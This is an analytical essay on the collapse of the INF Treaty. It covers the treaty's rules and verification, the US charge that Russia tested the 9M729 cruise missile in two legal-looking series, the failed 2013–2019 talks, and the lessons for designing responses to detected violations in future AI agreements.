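# The collapse of the INF Treaty and what it shows about responding to detected violations

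## What the INF Treaty banned and how it could end

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to give up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed it in Washington on 8 December 1987, and it entered into force on 1 June 1988. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*, the two superpowers had never before agreed to reduce their nuclear arsenals or to eliminate a whole category of nuclear weapon. The United States later accused Russia, the main heir to the Soviet obligations, of testing and deploying a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, but Russia denied it. The United States withdrew on 2 August 2019, thirty-one years after the treaty took effect. By then Russia had also suspended its obligations.

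Anyone who drafts an agreement to limit AI also has to plan for what happens when one party believes it has caught another cheating. The INF parties' options in that situation depended on the terms they had accepted in 1987 and on the general law of treaties.

### Why the two sides made the treaty

In the second half of the 1970s the Soviet Union began replacing its ageing SS-4 and SS-5 missiles, which carried one warhead each, with the SS-20, which carried three. Crews could move the SS-20 quickly and hide it. American accounts give its range as 4,000 or 5,000 kilometres. From Soviet territory it could hit most NATO countries in Europe, but no part of the United States except Alaska.

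The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* explains why that gap worried the European allies. NATO had no missiles or aircraft in Western Europe that could strike Moscow. A strike from American soil would invite Soviet retaliation against American cities, and some European leaders doubted that a president would "trade New York for Bonn". If Moscow shared that doubt, it might bully the allies one at a time.

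NATO's foreign and defence ministers responded in Brussels on 12 December 1979. In their communiqué, reprinted by German History in Documents and Images as *NATO's Dual-Track Decision* (1979), they agreed to station 108 Pershing II ballistic missile launchers and 464 ground-launched cruise missiles in Europe, all American and with single warheads, and to pursue arms control in parallel. According to the Congressional Research Service, most of the allies thought the Soviet Union was unlikely to bargain away the SS-20 unless it faced a similar threat.

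In November 1981 Reagan offered to cancel the American missiles if the Soviet Union dismantled all its SS-20s, SS-4s and SS-5s. Soviet negotiators wanted a ceiling of 300 missiles and aircraft on each side, with British and French forces counting towards the Western total. They walked out of the talks in November 1983, and American deployments went ahead. Formal talks resumed in March 1985, and in July 1987 Gorbachev accepted the elimination of both intermediate-range and shorter-range missiles worldwide, according to the narrative in the U.S. Department of State's *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty [INF Treaty]*.

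The American deployments gave Moscow something to trade for, but they don't prove that matching an opponent's missiles makes him give them up. The Arms Control Association dates the progress to Gorbachev's arrival as leader in March 1985, more than a year after the first American deployments, so it is hard to separate the effect of the missiles from that of the change of leadership.

Once the treaty was in force, each side had 18 months to eliminate its shorter-range missiles and three years to eliminate the rest. Crews blew missiles up, cut them apart or burned their stages. The protocol required crews to slice the airframe of an American cruise missile lengthwise and cut off the wings and tail at points other than the assembly joints, so that nobody could put it back together. By the deadline of 1 June 1991, the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles.

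### The rule and its exemptions

The INF Treaty (Reagan Library, 1987) covered two classes of ground-launched missile. "Shorter-range" missiles had a range capability of 500 to 1,000 kilometres, and "intermediate-range" missiles had one above 1,000 and up to 5,500 kilometres. After the elimination period, neither party could possess missiles of either class or launchers for them. Article VI also banned producing or flight-testing the missiles and producing their launchers, so a party could violate the treaty long before it deployed a missile.

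The treaty applied to both nuclear and conventional missiles, because its definitions depended on whether a missile delivered a weapon, not on the type of warhead. It covered only ground-launched missiles, so a cruise missile that could fly 2,000 kilometres was legal on a submarine or a bomber but illegal on a truck. Article VII also exempted missiles that a party had developed and tested solely to intercept objects above the earth's surface.

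The treaty defined range differently for ballistic and cruise missiles. A new ballistic missile's range was the greatest distance to which a party had tested it. A new cruise missile's range was the greatest distance it could fly in its standard design mode before running out of fuel. A cruise missile that had never flown beyond 500 kilometres could therefore still be illegal if its tanks held enough fuel to go further, so an accuser who had seen only short flights would have to argue from the missile's design.

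The treaty banned missiles and launchers by type. If one missile counted as intermediate-range, every missile of its type did, and if one launcher had contained or launched a banned missile, every launcher of that type counted as a launcher for it. The other side therefore did not have to prove the capability of each missile it saw. The rule also made it harder to return to compliance, because a state with an illegal missile had to eliminate every missile and launcher of that type and could not just withdraw a few from the field.

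The exemption that mattered most for what followed was Article VII(11). Designers of sea- and air-launched missiles often want to test them from land, and the article allowed this without counting the missiles as ground-launched. The missile had to be one "not to be used in a ground-based mode", and the test had to take place at a test site, from a fixed launcher that was used only for tests and that observers could distinguish from an operational launcher. The exemption therefore depended partly on what a government intended to do with the missile after the test, which satellite photographs of the launcher couldn't show. US intelligence later accused Russia of using the exemption as cover for the 9M729.

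### How each side checked the other

The State Department calls the verification rules the most detailed and stringent in nuclear arms control up to that time. The parties exchanged lists of their missiles, launchers and sites and updated them every six months. Inspectors compared the lists with what they found. They counted everything in the first months, watched the weapons being destroyed, and confirmed that bases had closed.

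For 13 years, each side could also inspect declared and formerly declared facilities at short notice, up to 20 times a year for the first three years, 15 for the next five, and ten for the last five. Each side could station inspectors permanently at the gates of one kind of missile plant, the Americans at Votkinsk in Russia and the Soviets at a plant in Magna, Utah.

These rights had two limits. First, the short-notice visits covered only sites that a party had at some point declared, so a state that wanted to build a forbidden missile could try to do it elsewhere. Second, the last on-site inspection rights expired after 13 years, on 31 May 2001, while the ban itself had no end date. The negotiators had designed the inspections around the destruction of known missiles, and they left each side to rely mostly on its own resources to detect new ones in later decades.

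Those resources were national technical means, a state's own satellites, radars and signal interception. Article XII, which had no expiry, forbade each party to interfere with the other's national technical means or to use concealment that impeded verification by them. It exempted the ordinary cover that units used in their deployment areas. In a dispute, though, evidence from these sources belongs to one side, and showing it to the other may reveal how good the satellites are.

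The Special Verification Commission was the treaty's forum for disputes. Under Article XIII, either party could call a meeting to "resolve questions relating to compliance with the obligations assumed" and agree on measures to make the treaty work better. The treaty contained almost nothing else about the commission. According to a history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, the negotiators had left its procedures undefined, so delegations had to work out a separate memorandum on them after the treaty was in force.

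The commission was useful for practical matters that both sides wanted to settle. Delegates agreed on inspection procedures at Votkinsk and the use of inspection equipment, and after the Soviet Union broke up they worked out how its successor states would take part. But the commission had no neutral members and no power to issue rulings, so it could find a violation only if the accused party agreed. It also fell out of use. Its November 2016 session, held to discuss the American charge, was its first since 2003, according to *INF Special Verification Commission Session Held This Week* (Tabirian, 2016).

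### Verifying without enforcing

The INF Treaty had strong provisions for verifying whether the parties kept its rules, particularly in its first 13 years. It had no means of enforcing those rules by making a violator comply again, or at least taking away what the violator had gained. Article XIV obliged the parties to comply, but none of the treaty's 17 articles gave a court or an arbitrator jurisdiction, set a penalty or provided for sanctions.

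Critics noticed this before the signing. In November 1987 a speaker at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, argued that verification was not enough. His talk, *A Positive Compliance Regime for the INF Treaty*, charged that for most of 65 years the United States had let arms-control violations pass, neither enforcing compliance nor offsetting the violators' gains. Another Heritage paper, *The Verification Issue*, rejected the assumption that a joint commission would give satisfactory answers to complaints, citing the Standing Consultative Commission, which heard compliance disputes under earlier US-Soviet agreements. Both pieces were advocacy by opponents of trusting Moscow, and the claim about 65 years of passivity is too sweeping to accept on their word. Their narrower point, that a government can have satellite proof that a missile exists and still have no agreed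 next step, doesn't depend on that history.

### The two legal ways out

With no court to turn to, a party that believed the other was cheating could protest, apply pressure from outside the treaty, or stop being bound by it. The law provided two ways to stop being bound.

The first was the withdrawal clause, Article XV. The treaty was of unlimited duration, but each party could leave if it decided that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject matter "have jeopardized its supreme interests". It had to give six months' notice and state what those events were. It did not have to allege a violation, and the other party had no right to contest its decision. The treaty's obligations continued during the six months, which gave the parties a last chance to bargain. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement that codified the general rules for treaties, a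 state may take back such a notice at any time before it takes effect. The United States gave its notice on 2 February 2019.

The second route was material breach. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention defines this as either a repudiation of the treaty that the convention does not permit or the violation of a provision "essential to the accomplishment" of the treaty's purpose. Possessing a type of missile that the treaty existed to abolish would plainly qualify, if the facts were as alleged, though a minor infraction such as a late notification would hardly do so. When one party to a two-party treaty commits a material breach, the other may invoke it as a ground for ending the treaty or suspending it in whole or in part.

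The rule is stricter for treaties with more than two parties. The other parties can terminate only by unanimous agreement, and a single state can at most suspend. It was arguable which rule applied to the INF Treaty. Two states had signed it, but after 1991 the United States treated twelve former Soviet republics as successors, and four of them (Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan) took an active part. The distinction mattered little in practice, because the United States could suspend the treaty under either rule and could withdraw completely under Article XV.

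The convention also has a procedure meant to stop states from inventing breaches. The accusing state must notify the other parties of its claim and, except in cases of special urgency, wait at least three months. If another party objects, the states involved must look for a peaceful settlement. If they haven't reached one within a year, either side can ask for a conciliation commission, whose report is not binding.

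The United States signed the convention on 24 April 1970, and President Nixon sent it to the Senate in November 1971, but the Senate has never consented to ratification. The convention's rules can still apply to the United States as customary international law, which states follow because they regard it as binding. In his report in the U.S. Senate's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1971), the secretary of state called the convention the "authoritative guide" to treaty law and the rule on material breach a "long-standing doctrine". The State Department later took the position, quoted in the American Society of International Law's *Benchbook on International Law* (2014), that "many of the provisions" of the convention are customary law. The right to respond to a material breach is safely among them, but the duty to go through conciliation is much harder to claim as custom. An American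 government could therefore rely on Article 60 without having accepted the conciliation procedure meant to test its accusation.

Suspension and withdrawal differ in speed and finality. A suspended treaty still exists, and the parties must not do anything that would obstruct its return to operation. Withdrawal from a two-party treaty ends it. But under the convention, both steps release the accused state as well as its accuser. Neither side has to carry out the treaty while it is suspended, and once it has ended, a state that had been hiding a forbidden missile may build it openly.

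## How the 9M729 was tested and detected

The United States accused Russia of developing a banned missile through two series of tests, each of which looked legal on its own. The American government published its fullest account of the tests on 30 November 2018, more than four years after its first public accusation. In *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, Coats, who oversaw the American intelligence agencies, explained how he thought Russia could pass the tests off as permitted ones.

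### The two series of tests

According to Coats, Russia probably began secret work on the 9M729 by the mid-2000s. It assigned the work to Novator, a design bureau then developing several similar cruise missiles. Russia first flew the missile from a fixed launcher to distances well over 500 kilometres. It then flew the same missile from a mobile launcher and kept those flights under 500 kilometres.

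The INF Treaty allowed naval and air-launched missiles to be tested from fixed launchers on land, so an observer could take a long flight from a fixed launcher for one of those tests. A short flight from a truck could look like a test of a missile with too little range for the treaty to cover. By combining the results, the designers knew that the 9M729 could cover the distance and that it worked on a mobile launcher. They never had to fly it a long way from a truck, which would have been an open violation.

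Testing the 9M729 at long range from a fixed launcher and at short range from a truck did not get around the INF Treaty. The treaty defined a cruise missile's range as the distance it could fly before running out of fuel, so the short flights didn't make the missile legal. The treaty exempted some fixed-launcher tests, but only for missiles not meant for ground-based use, and the mobile launcher was good evidence that this exemption had never applied.

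The argument fails if the two series involved different missiles. The Diplomat noted in December 2018 that proving the missiles were the same would presumably take advanced methods such as intercepting telemetry, the data a missile transmits to its engineers in flight. Photographs of the launchers would hardly be enough, because Russia was testing other, legal cruise missiles from the same site. Coats thought Russian planners had probably counted on those legal programmes to hide the violation.

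The United States never published the intercepts or images behind this account. *A Forced Decision* (2019), a Moscow Times op-ed that put the American government's case, claimed that Washington had given Russia the dates and coordinates of the tests. With these, Russia could check the charge against its own launch records, but outsiders had only the word of the two governments.

### From the first test to the public charge

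Coats dated the first tests only to the late 2000s. In *The INF Treaty's Two Ghosts* (2025), Christopher Ford, who handled arms control at the US National Security Council in 2017 and later at the State Department, dated the first illegal test to 2008. He cited a 2016 newspaper interview with Rose Gottemoeller, a senior State Department official under President Obama.

Some published chronologies misdate the missile's first test. *9M729 (SSC-8)*, a reference page from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, dates the start of flight testing to 2008, but its next sentence puts the first test in July 2014. The United States publicly declared Russia in violation that month, so Russia must have tested the missile before then.

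All the dates in the table except that of the American withdrawal come from Coats, Ford and CSIS. Ford gives only the year of the first test, so each lag is the difference between calendar years and could be off by nearly a year.

| Date | Step | Years after the first test |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2000s | Russia begins development | – |
| 2008 | Russia first tests the missile | 0 |
| May 2013 | The United States first raises the matter with Russia | 5 |
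| January 2014 | The United States informs its NATO allies | 6 |
| July 2014 | The United States publicly finds Russia in violation | 6 |
| 2015 | Russia completes the test programme | 7 |
| December 2016 | Russia moves a battalion from the test range to an operational base | 8 |
| November 2017 | The United States publicly names the missile | 9 |
| November 2018 | The United States describes the two series of tests | 10 |
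| August 2019 | The United States withdraws from the treaty | 11 |

When American diplomats first raised the missile in Moscow, Russia had been flight-testing it for about five years and needed roughly two more to finish. The work continued after the accusation, and CSIS lists a reported test on 2 September 2015, which US officials said stayed within 500 kilometres. In February 2017 American officials reported two battalions with the missile, one at Kapustin Yar, a test range in south-western Russia, and another that had moved from there to a base whose location they did not know. Each battalion had four launchers and an estimated six missiles per launcher, which would make about 48 missiles in total. By the end of 2018 CSIS put total production at fewer than 100.

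In 2013 Russia could have complied by cancelling a development programme, but because of the delay, by 2017 it would have had to disband units and destroy their weapons.

Republicans and Democrats in Washington quarrelled over why the first approach took five years. Some Republicans suspected the Obama administration of hiding the Russian tests until after the Senate approved New START, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, in 2010. Ford had worked for Senate Republicans and thought Obama's response to the violation was weak, but he did not endorse the suspicion. People he knew who had worked on the intelligence told him that the administration had not hidden the tests, and that collecting and validating the evidence had taken a long time. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, an American lobby group, dates the first official concern about the missile's legality to 2011, which would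 fit that explanation.

When the charge became public, the nuclear forces analyst Hans Kristensen guessed in the Federation of American Scientists' *Russia Declared In Violation Of INF Treaty* (2014) that either American agencies had argued for years over the missile's range or only a late test had gone past 500 kilometres. Coats's account suggests another reason for the delay. If the early flights were the long ones from a fixed launcher, they would have looked like legal tests of a naval missile at the time. Analysts could recognise a violation only after the same missile appeared on a mobile launcher, and Coats did not give the date of the first mobile test. Russia worked on the missile for roughly five years before anyone confronted it, but American analysts may have had convincing evidence for only part of that time.

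### Denial, then a legal missile

Russia at first denied that the missile existed. The U.S. State Department's *Russia's Violation of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018) counts more than 30 discussions with Russia since 2013 and says the denials lasted over four years. Coats said Russian officials also kept asking for more information, which he believed was an attempt to find out how the United States had detected the violation.

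Ford ended that phase on 29 November 2017, when he used the Russian designator, 9M729, in a speech in Washington. Russian officials then acknowledged a missile of that name but insisted its range was legal. Ford attributes this change of position to Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov, while DW's *Russia's controversial 9M729 missile system* attributes the first admission to Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Maria Zakharova in December 2017. Several later articles date the admission to November 2018, about a year too late.

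Russia's change of story damaged its credibility, but Moscow's defenders complained that Washington's story had changed too. An article from the Carnegie Endowment (2018) argued that Washington "did not have its story straight" because it had pointed first to the R-500, a cruise missile for the Iskander launcher, then to the naval Kalibr and only then to the 9M729. Part of that confusion came from outsiders. In July 2014 Kristensen named the Iskander's cruise missile as the likely violation, and he added a correction in December after Gottemoeller said publicly that it was not the Iskander. But the American government also left plenty of room for guesswork by not naming the missile in public for more than three years.

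Ryabkov gave a fuller defence in Moscow on 26 November 2018, four days before the United States published Coats's statement. According to The War Zone's *Russia Admits Its Allegedly Treaty-Busting Cruise Missile Exists, But Denies U.S. Claims* (2018), he said the Americans had the test dates wrong and had misunderstood which launchers Russia used. He described one of their main pieces of evidence as a satellite image of a suitable launcher at Kapustin Yar, and replied that Russia fired several kinds of missile from such vehicles, all within the treaty's limits. He also said the Americans had demanded the time and place of every test of this class of missile so that they could later pick out the "dubious" ones. He suspected them of using the dispute to gather intelligence on legal weapons.

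Some of this was hard for outsiders to refute. A government that asks for a complete list of tests may be seeking information it lacks, or it may be checking whether the other side leaves out flights that the first government already knows about. Neither government published the exchange, so outsiders could not tell which was the case.

Russia may also have lost the chance to scrap the missile quietly when it admitted that the missile existed. According to The War Zone, some experts had speculated that Moscow was staying silent to keep open a deal in which it would scrap the missile without ever confessing to it. A government that has publicly defended a weapon as legal finds it harder to destroy that weapon without appearing to admit guilt.

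### What Russia showed in January 2019

On 23 January 2019 the Russian defence and foreign ministries invited foreign military attachés and journalists to Patriot Park, an exhibition centre outside Moscow. They displayed a launcher and two of the missile's sealed transport canisters. A source told TASS that American officials had stayed away (*Foreign military attaches, media get a look at 9M729 for Iskander-M launchers*).

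Lieutenant-General Mikhail Matveyevsky, who commanded Russia's missile and artillery forces, presented the technical case. TASS's *Russia's new missile does not violate INF Treaty* records his main points:

- The 9M729 was a modernised 9M728, an older cruise missile that the United States had not accused of breaking the treaty. It had a more powerful warhead and a new control system, and most of its other parts were the same.
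- The changes had made it longer and heavier, which cut its maximum range by 10 kilometres to 480.
- Workers fuelled the missile at the factory, and troops could neither refuel it nor change the amount.
- Russia had fired it to its maximum range at Kapustin Yar on 18 September 2017, and it had flown less than 480 kilometres.
- Of the 100 missiles that Russia launched from Kapustin Yar between 2008 and 2014, every surface-to-surface missile had stayed below the treaty's limits, apart from strategic missiles covered by a separate agreement.

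Visitors to the display could learn the canister's outside dimensions and see that the new launcher carried four missiles instead of two, but they could not see the missile itself. The War Zone's *Russia Shows Off Parts of Its Controversial Cruise Missile System* (2019) compared the canister, about 7.9 metres long, with the RK-55, a ground-launched cruise missile that the Soviet Union had abandoned because of the INF Treaty. The RK-55 was only about 15 centimetres longer than the canister and had nearly the same diameter, so a missile with a banned range could have fitted inside.

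Opening the canister would not have been enough for a visitor to determine the missile's range. A cruise missile's range depends mainly on how much fuel its tank holds and how fast its engine burns it, and both are hidden under the skin. Russia supplied a cutaway diagram, but it showed only what Russia claimed was inside. The factory-fuelling rule doesn't establish the range either, since the factory could load more fuel if the tank has room. Nobody at Patriot Park could confirm that the missile on the diagram was the one that American intelligence had tracked. The War Zone raised the possibility that Russia had given the name 9M729 to a different, legal missile.

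The display did commit Russia to statements that could later be proved false. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, thought this obliged Washington to reply. In *Moscow shows the 9M729 missile* (2019), he singled out the claim about the launches of 2008 to 2014. The slides gave coordinates for the launch site, which he took to be those the United States had handed over, and Coats had spoken of tests "from the same site". Podvig argued that if the American account was true, officials could simply say that Matveyevsky was wrong about the launches from that site.

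He also noticed that the table of launches at the briefing left out naval missiles, although Russia must have tested its naval Kalibr somewhere. Matveyevsky's statement could be literally true but misleading if he was leaving out naval missiles and Russia had recorded the 9M729's long flights as naval tests. The Diplomat's *Russia Holds Briefing on Alleged INF Treaty-Busting Missile* (2019) made a related objection, that the briefing had not directly rebutted Coats's account of the fixed-launcher flights.

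Podvig had a point about the burden of reply. The two governments now disagreed over whether certain missiles had flown more than 500 kilometres from a known place in known years, rather than over how to interpret the treaty, and radar tracks or telemetry could have shown whether they had. The United States had good reason to keep such data secret, since publishing it could have taught Russia how to hide its next programme, so governments that had not seen the evidence had to decide how far to trust the American agencies.

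### What outsiders could calculate

Independent analysts could not check the flights, but they could estimate the missile's range from its size. Missile analyst Fabian Hoffmann did this in August 2025 in "The Moratorium That Was None", an essay in his newsletter, Missile Matters. He deliberately started from Russia's own figures. A version of the essay also appeared in The Insider as *With neighbors like these*.

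Russian officials had said that the 9M729 was 53 centimetres longer than the 9M728. Hoffmann assumed that the 9M728 was about 6.2 metres long, like the similar export version of the Kalibr, which put the 9M729 at 6.73 metres. A graphic from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, gave the same length and a diameter of 51.3 centimetres. After allowing for the folded wings, air inlet, internal structure and unusable fuel, he estimated that the tank could hold 433 litres, or about 407 kilograms of a dense cruise missile fuel.

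Hoffmann then assumed that the missile used a TRDD-50 turbofan engine, which powers the Kalibr family and burns about 314 kilograms of fuel an hour at full thrust. Cruising at 800 kilometres an hour should take about 60 per cent of that thrust and burn 188 kilograms an hour. At that rate, the fuel would last 2.16 hours and carry the missile roughly 1,728 kilometres.

Hoffmann acknowledged that the last digits of his result mean little, but the result is far above the limit. Even if the engine burned fuel at the full-thrust rate for the whole flight at the same speed, the missile would cover about 1,000 kilometres. On his cruising figures, it would run out of fuel at 480 kilometres only if it carried about 113 kilograms, little more than a quarter of his estimate. A designer could build such a missile, but it would waste most of the available space. In 2019, The War Zone had similarly questioned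 why Russia would develop a longer missile with a larger launcher and accept less range.

Podvig had concluded from the cutaway diagram that the 9M729 and the older 9M728 had virtually identical fuel tanks and engines. If so, Hoffmann's method would put the 9M728 over the limit as well, which Washington had never alleged. Hoffmann accepted this implication and wrote that the 9M728 may also have been illegal, and that it probably escaped controversy because Russia never flew it beyond 500 kilometres. Alternatively, the tank may take up less of the body than he assumed. His margin allows for a fair amount of error, but he was estimating the inside of a missile he had never examined.

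Hoffmann was impatient with analysts who treated the dispute as one government's word against another's, and he was mostly right on the question of range. He also acknowledged that nobody could verify the American flight data from unclassified sources. His estimate supports the conclusion that the missile was illegal, but it does not confirm the test history that Coats described.

Other published range estimates are higher, though not always better founded. News reports often repeat CSIS's figure of 2,500 kilometres, which comes from a 2017 report by a US Air Force intelligence centre. CSIS notes in a footnote that a "corrected" edition of that report removed the ground-launched version of the missile. Douglas Barrie of the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London think tank, put the range above 2,000 kilometres, according to The War Zone's *Russia's Treaty-Busting Screwdriver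 Cruise Missile Used Against Ukraine* (2025).

### Reports from Ukraine in 2025

New evidence about the 9M729's range emerged six years after the treaty ended. *Exclusive-Russia uses missile in Ukraine that led Trump to quit nuclear treaty* (Reuters, 31 October 2025) quoted Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, as saying that Russia had recently attacked his country with the missile. A second, unnamed senior Ukrainian official said Russia had fired it 23 times since 21 August and twice in 2022. A military source said that one missile fired on 5 October had flown more than 1,200 kilometres before hitting its target.

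If that figure is right, the missile flew two and a half times the maximum range Matveyevsky had announced. However, the figure comes from an unnamed source, and Ukraine stood to benefit from the story because it was asking Washington for long-range Tomahawk missiles at the time.

Reuters also reviewed images of debris from Lapaiivka, a Ukrainian village where an attack on 5 October killed four people. Two fragments were marked 9M729. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms-control scholar at Middlebury College, examined the images with other analysts and found that the tube, engine and engine panelling matched what he expected of the missile. The village is more than 600 kilometres from Russian territory, so a missile launched from the ground in Russia must have exceeded the treaty's 500-kilometre limit to reach it, even if the source's figure of 1,200 kilometres was wrong. This assumes that the launcher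 was in Russia and not in Belarus, which is much closer to the village.

Russia's defence ministry did not immediately answer Reuters about the report, and the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, referred journalists to the ministry, according to Dawn's *Kremlin refers questions to defence ministry on Russian missile strikes on Ukraine* (2025). William Alberque of the Pacific Forum, a think tank, said the American charge was proven and called on the experts who had doubted it to apologise. The War Zone, however, wrote that Russia's use of the missile was still not certain.

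The debris and the reported flight make the claimed 480-kilometre range very hard to believe, at least for the missile that Russia was firing in 2025. They are less direct evidence about the missile that Russia tested and deployed before the treaty ended in 2019, because Russia could have changed the design since then. Hoffmann's estimate helps in assessing the earlier missile because it uses dimensions that Russia released in January 2019, while the treaty was still in force.

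## Why the talks of 2013 to 2019 failed

American diplomats tried to bring Russia back into compliance without the evidence that later came from Ukraine. From 2013 to 2018 they raised the 9M729 more than 30 times, at every level of the Russian government. By the U.S. State Department's count, technical experts met on the subject only five times, each time at the request of the United States. Three were bilateral meetings, in September 2014, April 2015 and June 2018. The other two were sessions of the Special Verification Commission, in November 2016 and December 2017.

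### From private complaints to the commission

When American officials first complained in 2013, Russia replied that it had looked into the matter and considered the case closed. In July 2014, as the United States made its charge public, President Obama wrote to President Putin to propose high-level talks on preserving the treaty and on what Russia could do to comply again. According to the Congressional Research Service, Secretary of State John Kerry telephoned his Russian counterpart, Sergei Lavrov, with the same message.

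The two sides met in Moscow on 11 September 2014 to discuss only INF compliance. The Russians denied the violation, complained that the Americans had shown too little evidence, and accused the United States of breaking the treaty. The Americans explained why they thought their own programmes were legal. Later meetings went much the same way.

Rose Gottemoeller of the State Department still saw some value in the talks. In December 2015 she told a congressional committee that Russia knew its programme had been exposed and could not pursue it freely without confirming the accusation to the world. Russia had not yet deployed the missile, and embarrassment may have slowed the programme, but a year later a missile battalion moved from the test range to an operational base.

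The Arms Control Association's *Next Steps on U.S.-Russian INF Treaty Dispute* notes that neither party had taken this dispute to the Special Verification Commission before October 2016. By then American officials feared that Russia was building more missiles than a test programme needed, and they called a session.

Delegations from the United States, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine met in Geneva on 15 and 16 November 2016. The U.S. State Department's *Special Verification Commission (INF Treaty) Held 30th Session November 15-16 in Geneva* (2016) gives little beyond the dates and the delegations. *U.S., Russia Discuss INF Disputes* (Reif, 2016) reports that an official said afterwards that the department had nothing more to announce. The timing was also poor, because Donald Trump had won the presidential election a week earlier and Russia had little reason to make concessions to the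 outgoing administration.

The second session ran from 12 to 14 December 2017, two weeks after Washington publicly named the missile. Thomas Shannon, a senior State Department official, had just told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that Russia must eliminate the missile completely and verifiably. Russia reportedly insisted that the 9M729 had never flown to a banned range and that the test telemetry did not support the American charge. The delegations agreed only that the treaty remained important and that they would work to preserve it.

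### The Geneva meeting of January 2019

The last serious exchange took place in Geneva on 15 January 2019, after Trump had announced that the United States would leave the treaty and during a 60-day American ultimatum. Andrea Thompson, the under secretary of state for arms control, led the American delegation, and Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov led the Russian one.

Russia reportedly offered to display the 9M729 and show that it could not fly to a banned range if the United States showed that its missile-defence launchers in Romania could not be converted to fire cruise missiles. The Americans refused and demanded that Russia destroy the missile, its launchers and the supporting infrastructure. Thompson said an inspection would not let them "confirm the distance that missile can travel". The Russians said they were willing to keep talking, but Thompson had no plans for another meeting.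 Eight days later Russia showed foreign attachés a launcher and sealed canisters.

Washington had sounded slightly more flexible in December. In the U.S. State Department's *Briefing on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF)* (2018), Thompson told reporters that Russia could get rid of the missile or the launcher, or alter the system so it no longer exceeded the permitted range, provided others could verify the result. Her stricter position in Geneva better fitted the treaty's ban on whole types of missile, and Shannon had also asked for complete elimination a year earlier. But altering the missile was the only option that might have let Russia comply without scrapping the whole programme.

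Officials met three more times before the American withdrawal took effect. Topychkanov and Davis's *Russian–United States nuclear arms control and disarmament* lists a meeting of the two countries' top generals in Vienna in March, talks between Secretary of State Mike Pompeo and Putin in Sochi in May, and another session between Thompson and Ryabkov in Prague in June. None of the meetings made progress. Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty on the day the generals met. The Special Verification Commission did not meet at all in 2019.

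### Russia's counter-charges

Russia made three accusations of its own. The most serious concerned the Mk-41, a set of vertical launch tubes from which American warships fire both missile-defence interceptors and Tomahawk cruise missiles. The United States installed a version on land in Romania as part of Aegis Ashore, a missile-defence system, and planned another in Poland. Russia argued that a launcher on land that could fire a Tomahawk was a launcher for banned missiles. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's timeline, *U.S.-Russia Arms Control in Peril*, dates this accusation to 28 July 2014, the same week that Washington published its own.

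The United States replied that the land version shared some structural parts with the naval one but was a different launcher. It lacked the software, fire-control hardware and support equipment needed to fire a Tomahawk.

Independent experts disagreed about whether that settled the legal question. The Congressional Research Service thought the Russian charge did not fit the treaty's definitions, because they covered launchers for ground-launched missiles and nobody had tested the Mk-41 with one. Kevin Ryan, a former US Army officer, was more critical of Washington in *After the INF Treaty* (2017). He pointed out that the treaty dealt with missiles, launchers and support equipment as separate items, so leaving out the equipment could not make a forbidden launcher legal.

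Ryan also thought the United States might have come so close to a violation that the difference from Russia's conduct was "negligible". That goes too far, because by his own account the American capability was unintended and untested, while Russia appeared to have tested and deployed its missile. But both he and the Congressional Research Service thought Washington should consider doing more to reassure Russia. A Russian observer could not tell from outside whether a launcher had the right software, and earlier arms-control agreements had required visible differences between similar systems with different purposes.

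The second accusation was about the target missiles the United States used to test its interceptors. It built some of them from the motors of retired Minuteman II missiles. One of these, the Hera, flew about 1,000 kilometres. American officials replied that the treaty allowed older booster stages for research and that the targets had never carried warheads, so they were not weapons. Ryan found this defence weaker for a newer family of targets, because the exemption covered only "existing types" of stage and the Missile Defense Agency had ordered new ones. He called for a review by American officials but did not claim to have found a violation.

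Russia's third charge was that armed drones were cruise missiles, because the treaty described a cruise missile as an unmanned, self-propelled vehicle that flies by aerodynamic lift. The Americans answered that a drone takes off, releases its weapons and returns, while a missile makes a one-way trip. Ryan thought the Russian argument was illogical, since two things can share a general description without being the same. He also cited notes the two governments exchanged in May 1988, in which they agreed that the ban applied to missiles.

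The Mk-41 complaint deserved a better answer than it got, but it can't explain why Russia built the 9M729. Russia began testing the missile about eight years before the Romanian site became operational in May 2016.

### Why the two sides got stuck

Convincing evidence would have exposed how the United States had collected it. American officials gave Russia the coordinates of the tests, the internal designator of the launcher's chassis and the names of the companies involved. They gave the public much less, which State Department officials told Ryan was to protect sources and methods. But if the charge was true, the Russian government already knew what it had fired and did not need convincing. The proof would have mattered most to other governments and their voters, who could have put pressure on Moscow.

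Many of Washington's allies hesitated for years. Thomas Horlohe (2015), a German analyst, found it strange that West European governments had said almost nothing, although they benefited most from the treaty. He noted that some analysts sympathetic to Obama's arms-control policy suspected that the evidence was weak. In October 2018, more than four years after Washington had informed its allies, NATO's secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, called a violation only "the most plausible assessment". NATO's foreign ministers dropped that caution on 4 December, a few days after the United States published its account of the two test series. By then Trump had also announced the withdrawal, so the ministers may have been showing unity as much as responding to new evidence.

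In principle, the commission could have got around this problem. The Congressional Research Service described a procedure in which the United States would list the suspicious tests, Russia would bring its flight data, and both countries' experts would examine the data together. But Russia would have learned from the list which flights the Americans had tracked, and it would have had to hand over data that might prove it had violated the treaty.

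Denial did Russia little harm and gave it time to finish testing the missile and deploy it. Each time Russia asked for more detail, it prolonged the argument, whether or not it learned anything about American intelligence. Admitting the violation would have brought an immediate demand to destroy the missile. Russia could have used the treaty's withdrawal clause, but the Congressional Research Service suggested that it may have stayed in the treaty to delay an American response while it finished the weapon.

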